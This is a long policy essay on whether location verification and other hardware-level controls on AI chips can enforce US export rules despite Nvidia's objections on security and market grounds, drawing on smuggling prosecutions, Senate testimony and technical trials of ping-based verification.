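# Whether hardware-level enforcement on AI chips can be reconciled with chip vendors' security and market concerns

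## What hardware-level enforcement is and why vendors resist it

Hardware-level enforcement uses functions in a chip, its firmware or its management software to check or impose a legal restriction after the chip is sold. The chips at issue are AI accelerators, processors that perform very large numbers of calculations at once and do most of the computation in training and running AI models. The United States restricts their export, above all to China, and has so far relied on licences, company due diligence, customs checks and prosecutions to enforce the restrictions. Proposals to add hardware-level enforcement range from chips that can prove roughly where they are to chips that stop working when their licences expire. Nvidia, the largest vendor (designer and seller) of accelerators, has held back from endorsing such requirements, and the industry's trade bodies have lobbied against them.

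Hardware-level enforcement is meant to fill a gap in export controls, which assume that someone can check who is using a chip after the sale and notice when it passes through a third country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

### From designer to cloud tenant

Nvidia designs its accelerators, and a foundry, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, fabricates the silicon. Very few firms can do either job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why hardware is a promising point of control. Up to this point, Nvidia can account for every unit because everyone who handles the chips is working to its order.

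Nvidia sells the chip to a computer manufacturer, which builds it into a server with other companies' components and supplies the finished machine to a data centre or cloud provider. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described this chain to the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). The server maker may sell to the data-centre operator through a distributor. The operator may be a giant cloud company, a neocloud (a firm that mainly rents out AI chips) or a business that uses the machines itself. If the operator rents them out, the chain also includes a cloud tenant, who runs programs on the chip over a network and never touches it.

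Once a server maker sells a server, the chip vendor can no longer directly track the chips inside. The vendor knows its own customers, but it learns about their customers only if someone tells it or if they come to it for support or a partnership. Even if the vendor refuses to deal with a suspect buyer, that buyer can still get chips from the vendor's other customers. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), cites reports that Nvidia put the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, and that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

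Cloud tenants are a separate problem because no hardware has to move. A Chinese company can train models from abroad on a server that stays for years in the building named on its export paperwork. Location checks would not catch this, and the US government wrote a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

### What the export rules cover

The US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them and decides on licence applications. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)", a phrase used throughout BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

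An export is a shipment from the United States to another country. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, as when a distributor in Malaysia sells servers to a data centre there. US jurisdiction covers all three. It also covers many chips that never enter the United States, because the foreign direct product rule applies to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

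Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user for which it isn't authorised. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route, in which a shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally and someone then relabels them and ships them to China. Under the EAR, that is a lawful export followed by an unlawful re-export, and whoever re-exports the chips may have no contract with the vendor. A location check might well expose a re-export to China, but it could miss an in-country transfer to a front company across town because the chip barely moves.

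The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the original restrictions on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them and blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Policy towards China had loosened in the meantime. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The following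 month BIS began to review exports of the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to China case by case, provided the chip's "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. (Total processing performance is peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length of the numbers. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives roughly 15,800.) Stronger chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, still face a presumption of denial, as do re-exports and in-country transfers of even the weaker chips. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the approved chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The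 Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Four functions, from reporting to disabling

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Ranking them by how much control they take from the chip's owner is more useful for export control and gives four functions: reporting a chip's state, verifying its location, restricting what it can do, and disabling it.

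Reporting is the least demanding form of enforcement. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for operations performed, memory accesses, traffic to neighbouring chips and power draw, and management software can read and transmit such figures. The vendor has to supply the software, and the owner has to install it and allow it to send reports. The owner gives up some confidentiality, since weeks of steady full-power operation are a fair sign that somebody is training a large model. However, engineers designed these counters for debugging, firmware can access them, and Ansari rates them the poorest basis for metering against an owner who wants to cheat.

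Verifying location needs more parties. In the version that researchers discuss most, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with a key stored inside it, and the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The vendor must make the signing function available, someone must run the servers, and someone must follow up when a reply comes late or not at all. The owner can no longer keep the chip's rough location secret or disconnect it entirely from outside networks. The method need not reveal an exact address or the data on the chip, and it gives an honest owner an inexpensive way to show that it still has the chips.

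A restriction changes what the machine can do. Training the largest models requires thousands of accelerators that exchange data at very high speed, so one proposal that O'Gara and colleagues examine is to encrypt the links between chips and limit how many can join together. A small business could still run models on a few accelerators, but a buyer who quietly assembled a large cluster could not use it as a single system. The vendor has to design the limit into the chip before selling it, and if the limit is fixed, nobody has to do anything afterwards. The owner loses capacity or flexibility, and probably some resale value.

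A disabling mechanism can make the whole chip unusable, either because somebody sends a command that stops it or because it depends on a permission that somebody can withhold. O'Gara and colleagues call one form of the latter offline licensing, in which the chip performs operations only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. In a design that Ansari reviews, many small security blocks spread across the chip each check the licence independently. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The obstacle is therefore the lack of working prototypes rather than silicon area. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough to matter. The vendor would have to build the licensing mechanism,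 an issuer would have to hold the keys and grant renewals, and the owner would have to keep obtaining them, with no assurance that the chip would continue to run without someone else's consent.

Reports and location checks produce information that a person must then act on, by refusing the next order, opening an investigation or sending an inspector. Restrictions and disabling act on the machine directly, so an error affects the owner before anyone has looked at the case. Advocates do not always separate the two. O'Gara and colleagues, explaining how location checks could spare third countries from export controls, write in the same sentence of learning where the chips are and of "deactivating them" if they turn up in a restricted country. This gives vendors some reason to suspect that a request for location data will later expand to include disabling chips, although location verification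 does not technically require the ability to disable them.

### What the vendors object to

Vendors and their trade bodies make three claims, often together: that a vendor cannot know where its chips go, that built-in controls make chips unsafe, and that such controls will drive customers away from American companies.

Before the Senate, Huang relied on the claim that Nvidia lacks information about where its chips end up. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he conceded smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem is too complex. By McGuire's account, Huang also maintained that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to, which is a claim about responsibility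 rather than knowledge. Even if Nvidia does lack the information today, that is a poor argument against location verification, which would supply it. Nvidia seems to accept this in practice, since the written testimony presents Fleet Intelligence, the company's monitoring software for data-centre chips, as a tool to help detect and prevent smuggling.

The safety claim is that any means for a vendor or government to control a working chip could also be used by someone who steals the right key or finds the right bug. Nvidia made this argument after Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of its processors. In a statement that Transformer summarises, the company denied that its chips contain "kill switches" (remote disabling by command) or backdoors (access or control that the owner has not authorised and cannot remove), and argued that both are bad ideas. Transformer replies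 that a location check based on signal delay requires neither. That is right, but even a location check adds code and an external communication channel, and O'Gara and colleagues list leaks of owners' data and intellectual property among the field's unsolved problems. The safety claim is strongest against remote disabling, because a successful attacker could shut down the machines rather than only learn where they are.

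Vendors could lose foreign sales even if the controls are safe, because a buyer who suspects they are unsafe, or dislikes the idea of a US agency watching its data centre, may switch to another supplier if one is available. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the "burdensome" tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported advanced chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. They asked for a technical feasibility review before any legislation. The rival that vendors have most reason to fear is Huawei, though Transformer judged its chips to be still far behind in quality and scale. Huang told the senators that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Vendors have a financial interest in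 being believed about lost sales, which doesn't make the claim false but is a reason to ask for evidence, such as lost orders or statements from buyers.

### What reconciliation would require

Reconciling enforcement with these concerns would require a mechanism that makes diversion significantly harder while leaving the owner's security and the buyer's reasons to buy largely intact.

"Materially harder" is a lower bar than "impossible". Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, so that interference shows, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than absolutely tamper-proof. For smuggling, the relevant measures are the share of diverted chips that somebody detects in time to act and how much the mechanism adds to a smuggler's costs. A check fails if a smuggler can defeat it by unplugging a cable and nobody follows up when the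 chip stops reporting, even if the check is harmless to everyone else.

The security condition concerns the lawful owner, who is most likely to have the mechanism switched on. The mechanism may add some risk, as any new function does, but it must not give outsiders a new way to read the owner's data or halt the owner's work.

Vendors tend to compare a chip with location verification to the same chip without it, which makes verification look like nothing but a burden. But many buyers now need an export licence to get the chip at all. Since 19 November 2026, most exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have needed one. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that the agency sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in those countries. A data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur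 might gladly accept a location check if BIS offered a quicker licence in return.

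## Whether a vendor can know where its chips go

Jensen Huang repeatedly told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia follows US export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). When a senator asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to tenants with links to China's military, Huang said of such end users that "obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

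He is surely right about control, since Nvidia cannot stop a stranger in Malaysia from loading a server onto a lorry. But a vendor might detect a re-export that it could not prevent. A vendor that says it cannot detect re-exports may mean that no technology can locate a chip after sale, that it has no contractual right to check, that checking is too much work, or that the law does not require it. These are different claims, and a vendor could easily have no legal duty to check even if the technology exists.

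### From "no evidence" to an admission

Members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That month Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. His statement was weaker than it sounded, because a company that doesn't track its chips after sale will have little evidence either way.

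Nvidia's position then changed in stages. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence and confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in. It would not elaborate on whether this could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In March 2026, after US prosecutors had brought two smuggling cases in two weeks, Nvidia said that its "due diligence process works well" and that the would-be smugglers had received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. By October 2026 the company was calling the known diversion "insignificant" and "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already had, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

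At the December hearing, Huang publicly admitted for the first time that chips are smuggled. He had resigned as chief executive on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after reports of a personal relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, of diverting chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Huang said the smuggling happens after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer manufacturers. He also said that employees of one systems maker, which he did not name, had worked to divert machines to China, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia CEO Tells Senators Computers With Its Chips Are Being Smuggled* (2026).

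Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang over Nvidia's earlier denials. "It was not a lie," he replied, in Mollman's account, because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. In his written testimony, he similarly said he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them. These statements describe what Nvidia believed about its customers, and they could be true even if smugglers bought heavily from server makers.

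NPR reports that Huang testified he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. So he already knew a large customer was under investigation when he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. An investigation doesn't prove diversion, but it was a reason for him to say "we don't know" instead of "no evidence".

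### What prosecutors and reporters have found

In the largest criminal case, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men on 19 March 2026. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the server maker Supermicro in 1993, according to Fortune (2026). Federal agents arrested Liaw and Ting-Wei Sun, while Ruei-Tsang Chang remained a fugitive, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

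Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at an intermediary in South-East Asia to order servers from Supermicro. The servers, often assembled in the United States, went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the intermediary. At that point, on paper, they had reached their buyer. Prosecutors say a logistics firm then removed the original packaging, put the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them unlawfully to China.

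Prosecutors say servers worth about $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. The $2.5 billion in headlines is roughly what the intermediary spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. At an assumed price of $400,000 per eight-chip server, $510 million buys about 1,275 servers, or some 10,000 chips. If the shipments happened as alleged, they took place in or just before the month when Huang said there was no evidence of smuggling.

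These are allegations against individuals. Supermicro said that the indictment named neither the company nor its chief executive, Charles Liang, but acknowledged that all three defendants were associated with the company, according to *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges* (Rubenfeld, 2026).

In the second March case, three defendants allegedly began plotting in May 2023 to get servers from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. The Justice Department says they named Thai companies as the purported buyers. Nvidia made its comment about due diligence after these charges. The company can fairly take credit for turning the defendants away, but its statement covers only chips bought directly from Nvidia, and both cases involve servers from computer makers.

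The public evidence about Megaspeed is stronger for warning signs than for diversion itself. Chris McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts the company's early history from New York Times reporting. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singapore entity. Three weeks before that ownership change, the United States had blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China. Megaspeed had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed billions and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Sellers needed no licence to ship them because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

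None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, says no verifiable evidence supports the reports, and has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Bot Mutiny. Huang said Nvidia was still investigating and was learning of possible Megaspeed affiliates "through media reports, just as you are".

Nobody has established how many chips smugglers have moved in total. McGuire considered that the most important question for the hearings, and says that Huang could not or would not answer it. The criminal cases establish only a minimum, if the charges are true. If investigators catch half of all smuggling by value, the real total is twice what they have found, and if they catch a tenth, it is ten times as much. Nvidia says it cannot see its chips after sale, so when it calls diversion "insignificant", it is describing only what others have detected and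 is badly placed to judge the rest.

### The technology works for owners who cooperate

Vendors' weakest argument is that they have no technical means of locating a chip. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips after sale was readily available and that Nvidia's products already contained much of it. Independent technical experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

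Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement the Chip Security Act's location requirements. He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in its being feasible.

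If Foster remembers correctly, Nvidia privately assured a legislator of something that its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, has publicly questioned. In March 2026 the association opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's assurance and the association's position could both be true. Nvidia may be able to do something that other members cannot, and equipping every exported advanced chip by a legal deadline is harder than offering software to willing customers. "Untested" is also a much easier claim to defend than "infeasible", and a trial would settle whether the mandates are feasible.

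Evidence other than Foster's memory also counts against the technical claim. Nvidia itself has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for such checks and says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia was privately demonstrating an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia officially presented the software as a way for operators to oversee their fleets and monitor the health of their chips. A year later Huang was presenting Fleet Intelligence to the Senate as a tool against smuggling.

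A narrower version of the claim is true. Nvidia cannot locate a chip through software that the owner declines to install, and smugglers will decline. Huang warned the senators that not all customers or countries would accept Fleet Intelligence. The problem is therefore getting owners to take part, which a vendor can partly address through its terms of sale.

### What a contract can reach

Nvidia usually has a contract only with the server maker, so it has no automatic right to inspect a data centre two sales away. But it can require the server maker to include flow-down clauses in its contract with the next buyer, which impose terms such as naming the final user, reporting any resale and admitting inspectors. A vendor can also set terms through a certification scheme for cloud providers, because providers want certification and the vendor can refuse or withdraw it.

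Nvidia staff have visited the data centres of one customer, Megaspeed. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly went to great trouble to fool the manufacturer's compliance team, which suggests that the team had some way of checking. It is therefore hard to accept the lack of a contractual right to check as a fixed fact about the industry, since somebody agreed to each sale made without one.

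Contracts are worse at stopping a buyer who breaks them. A vendor's main sanction is to refuse further sales, and Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia had cut it off. McGuire suggests that one of these customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US government's trade blacklist. Companies can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because US export controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Nvidia could still have required every direct customer to honour its "do not sell" list. This would have covered a buyer that the law missed, although Nvidia would have had to share the list and police compliance.

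### What inspectors can find

Even a vendor with the right to inspect has limited staff, and Nvidia's chips are spread over many sites. Huang testified that a global team evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and looks for red flags. Nvidia has now added a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. This effort is substantial, but it would not be enough to track each chip manually.

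Smuggling on the scale that worries governments involves very large orders, and there are far fewer buyers of that size than there are chips, so a vendor can check the buyers without tracking every chip. The intermediary in the Supermicro case spent about $2.5 billion in two years. Megaspeed's $33 million of assets at the end of 2023 were a tiny fraction of the purchases that followed. Anyone with Megaspeed's accounts and ownership history could have seen that it deserved a closer look, without any data from a chip. Each sign has an innocent explanation, since young cloud companies often borrow heavily once they have signed a large tenant, but the combination would still justify a visit before the next shipment.

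An inspector who visits after delivery, in what is usually called a post-shipment check, can count the servers, compare serial numbers with the sales records and see whether the building has enough power and cooling to run them. Servers still in their boxes long after delivery are suspicious, because idle accelerators lose value quickly. Refusing an inspection is also suspicious, and a refusal led Nvidia to distrust Megaspeed. Huang told the senators that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times. The visit did not show where any missing chips had gone, but it gave Nvidia's general counsel enough reason to put Megaspeed on the no-ship list.

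The Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the manufacturer's machines, to deceive its compliance team, according to Fox News. Prosecutors say the scheme repeatedly deceived both corporate compliance staff and US export control authorities, Rubenfeld reports. Sending government inspectors instead of the vendor's own staff would therefore not in itself have solved the problem.

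Better inspection procedure would solve part of the problem. An inspector can expose a non-working replica by switching it on. If one server in ten at a site is fake, an inspector who tests 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.9³⁰), even if the site holds thousands of servers. The inspector has to choose the servers, because an operator would offer 30 real ones. The test should also identify the chip, since a working server can carry a label copied from a missing one. A reply signed with a key inside the chip would do that.

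A site visit lasts a day or two at most, whatever procedure it follows. The $510 million of servers in the indictment allegedly left within about three weeks. If an operator starts shipping servers out the day after passing an annual inspection, the seller may not find out for almost a year. An operator with several sites might also move the same servers between them ahead of the inspectors, unless the inspectors visit every site at once or compare serial numbers across sites. A physical count doesn't show who is using the machines over a network. Site checks work best when a seller already suspects a buyer and can arrive with little warning. To track a whole fleet continuously, a vendor needs regular reports from the machines themselves.

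Having people constantly monitor every chip would therefore be too much work, but a vendor can feasibly scrutinize its largest and most unusual buyers, as Nvidia already tries to do.

### What the law requires today

Vendors' strongest claim is that no law obliges them to track chips after a lawful sale. The Chip Security Act would create such a duty, and its sponsors would hardly need it if one already existed. The draft would let companies comply through facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

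Export law takes account of what a seller knows about a buyer, so having no duty to track its chips doesn't excuse a vendor that ignores obvious warnings. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told Huang that she could not tell whether his ignorance was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". McGuire sees at least a "massive compliance failure" and leaves investigators to determine what Nvidia knew.

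Huang also wrote, correctly, that no company alone can stop smuggling, but that is not an argument against requiring a company to report what it can see. Nvidia can see more than most. Foster said he never asked its representatives why the company was not adopting tracking voluntarily if it was feasible. One likely reason is that a vendor that tracks its chips may discover that a profitable customer is diverting them, and would then have to stop selling to that customer, while a competitor that did not track its chips could keep selling. A legal duty that applied to every vendor would remove much of that competitor's advantage.

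## What location verification can and cannot show

A legal duty to track chips would achieve little if owners could report false locations. The most widely studied way to check a chip's location is to time a message to the chip and back. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the sender. The method is good at confirming that a chip is roughly where it should be, but much worse at proving that it is somewhere else.

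### Timing a signed reply

The check uses a landmark, a server whose location the verifier knows. The landmark sends the chip a long random number, and the chip signs it with a private key stored inside it and returns the signature. The landmark times the exchange and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that BIS could periodically ask exporters or users to start such an exchange with the nearest landmark.

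The signature is a simple form of attestation, in which a device proves its identity with a signed statement. Fuller versions also prove what firmware the device is running. Without the signature, the landmark's measurement would show only that some machine had replied quickly. The signature and the timing must also belong to the same reply, or the delay may measure the distance to a different machine. The chip needs little else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a much more ambitious secure processor for AI chips, concedes that location checks require only reliable proof of identity.

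If the round trip takes time T and the signal travels at speed v, the signal has covered at most v × T, and half of that was the way back. The distance d between landmark and chip is therefore limited by

d ≤ v × T / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends a challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, the 5,000 km round trip takes at least 17 ms at the vacuum speed and about 25 ms in fibre. If the reply arrives after 6 ms, the chip is at most 900 km away (600 km if the whole route is fibre), so it cannot be in Shenzhen. It could still be in Singapore, Sumatra or southern Thailand, so the reply rules out China but doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia.

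If the reply takes 30 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 km of the landmark, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. A chip in the next room could also take that long to reply if the network was congested, the cable route was indirect or the server was busy. A slow reply therefore does not show whether the chip is nearby or far away. The landmark can repeat the challenge and keep the fastest reply, since these causes can only add time, but if every reply is slow, the verifier has to find out why by other means.

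The chip spends part of the delay signing. If signing takes at least p milliseconds, the limit on distance tightens to v × (T − p) / 2. With p at 2 ms, the 6 ms reply puts the chip within 600 km instead of 900 km, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Subtracting p is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster than the verifier assumes. O'Gara and colleagues treat converting delay into distance and combining several distances into a position as separate technical problems.

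Extra landmarks narrow down the chip's possible location because it must lie inside every circle. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites earlier research which found that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. A landmark very close to the chip can locate it more precisely than its owner may want. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more private version in which the chip itself times the exchange and certifies only that it is inside a permitted area.

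GPS would be far more precise than timing, but its signals rarely reach a server rack indoors. It is also easier to falsify, which is why *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, IAPS, 2024) preferred timing. A smuggler has to move a chip across a border to gain anything, and a coarse measurement is enough to detect that for most borders.

### Trials on existing chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that a rudimentary form of location verification already works on Nvidia's H100. Kellerman describes what is probably the same trial in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. Using only publicly available tools, a start-up programmed an H100 to ping Google data centres around the world, estimated its distance from each from the response times, and located the chip to within 500 km. That is too imprecise to tell whether a chip is in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore,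 which are some 300 km apart, but it can show that a chip in either city is not in Shenzhen, which is still 2,000 km away after allowing for the error.

The start-up's estimate depends on how fast messages usually travel along those routes, whereas a limit based on the speed of light holds even if the network behaves oddly. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the stricter approach on a rented cloud machine with a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of accelerator Nvidia makes). The experimenters recorded the shortest round trip between the machine and measurement points with published coordinates, and drew the corresponding circle around each point. They then checked the true site and 11 decoy data-centre locations around the world against the circles. The true site passed, and the method ruled out nine decoys. It could not exclude the other two,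 perhaps because they were close to the true site or because no measurement point was near enough to separate them.

In the same trial, one of the 169 measuring points that responded had the wrong registered location. It recorded a round trip of less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible over the registered distance, and the software discarded it because it was inconsistent with the rest. An enforcement system would need measuring points with verified locations.

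These results are encouraging for such cheap tools. But the experimenters operated the machines themselves and wanted the checks to work, so the trials only measure accuracy with a cooperative owner. The cloud trial also timed the rented machine as a whole, which is a weaker test than timing a reply signed by the GPU. Neither result shows how often a check would fail across thousands of chips in ordinary use.

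Estimates of how long a full system would take depend on what they include. AI Frontiers quotes Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, who thinks Nvidia could write the firmware update without much work because the communication hardware is already on the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible, but estimates that it would take two to four years and warns of relatively low precision. That paper is about treaties between states that distrust each other, which probably explains some of the difference. Beyond writing the update, someone also has to set up the landmarks and get owners to install the software.

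### CSET's comparison of methods

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared timing with its alternatives in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. They judged each method by four criteria, roughly defined here: verifiability (whether an outsider can confirm the answer), accuracy (how closely the method fixes the location), security (how well it withstands tampering) and repeatability (how often someone can run the check again).

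CSET found ping-based verification and physical inspection to be the most feasible methods. It found pings more robust than other geolocation techniques, inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections. Inventory software does poorly on verifiability because it largely records what the owner enters. An inspector can see the chips directly, but each extra site needs another visit. A landmark can challenge another thousand chips at little extra cost. CSET therefore concluded that pings are more cost-effective than inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows. A companion cost-benefit analysis, summarised on CSET's export controls page, recommends a ping system supplemented by a small number of physical inspections.

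Inspections follow up on leads from the timing system. If a chip in Penang stops responding to pings, an inspector can find out whether it was stolen or a cable broke, which the timing system cannot determine. The inspector knows to visit Penang, rather than one of several hundred other sites, because of the missed pings.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than the 2024 IAPS paper's finding that a delay-based system looked feasible and relatively cheap. At an assumed $200 a month for a rented server, 500 landmarks would cost $1.2 million a year. Integrating the software, recording where every chip is supposed to be, and investigating chips that don't respond are likely to cost more, and those costs grow with the number of chips and buyers.

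The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) estimates that the Chip Security Act would cost the government $12 million over 2026–2031. BIS would have extra work equivalent to ten full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. The estimate leaves out what vendors and data centres would spend. It is also not the price of a ping network, because exporters could comply in other ways.

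Even a much larger sum would be small compared with the value of the trade that location verification is meant to catch. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, by CSET and Tavenner, reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. At $34,000 each, the price that the research group Epoch AI gives for an H100 in 2022, those chips would be worth about $15 billion. The comparison would hold even if the estimate were several times too high, so cost is a weak objection to location verification. How much diversion it would catch matters more.

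CSET expects location verification to generate leads for investigators and impose costs on smugglers, but finds that "significant shortcomings" limit its effectiveness and net value, and that these have received too little attention. It advises regulators to let each responsible company choose a method at first, then decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. This approach seems sensible given how little anyone knows about failure rates in large fleets, and it partly answers the industry's complaint that the technology is untested. CSET would have a certified third party run the landmark servers.

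### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers software that performs part of location verification. It announced Fleet Intelligence as an optional, "customer-installed" maintenance tool and made it generally available for free in May 2026.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's (2026) documentation, the agent collects the GPUs' power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and error codes, along with the server's processor, disk and network activity and details of its drivers and other software. These data show how heavily the machines are being used but do not identify the work they are doing. The agent sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows them to the operator on a dashboard. It can read the machine's settings but not change them, and Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can check what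 it sends.

On the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the agent also runs an attestation check, daily or on demand:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia.
3. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that the company produced when it built the firmware.
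4. The service returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the operator's dashboard.

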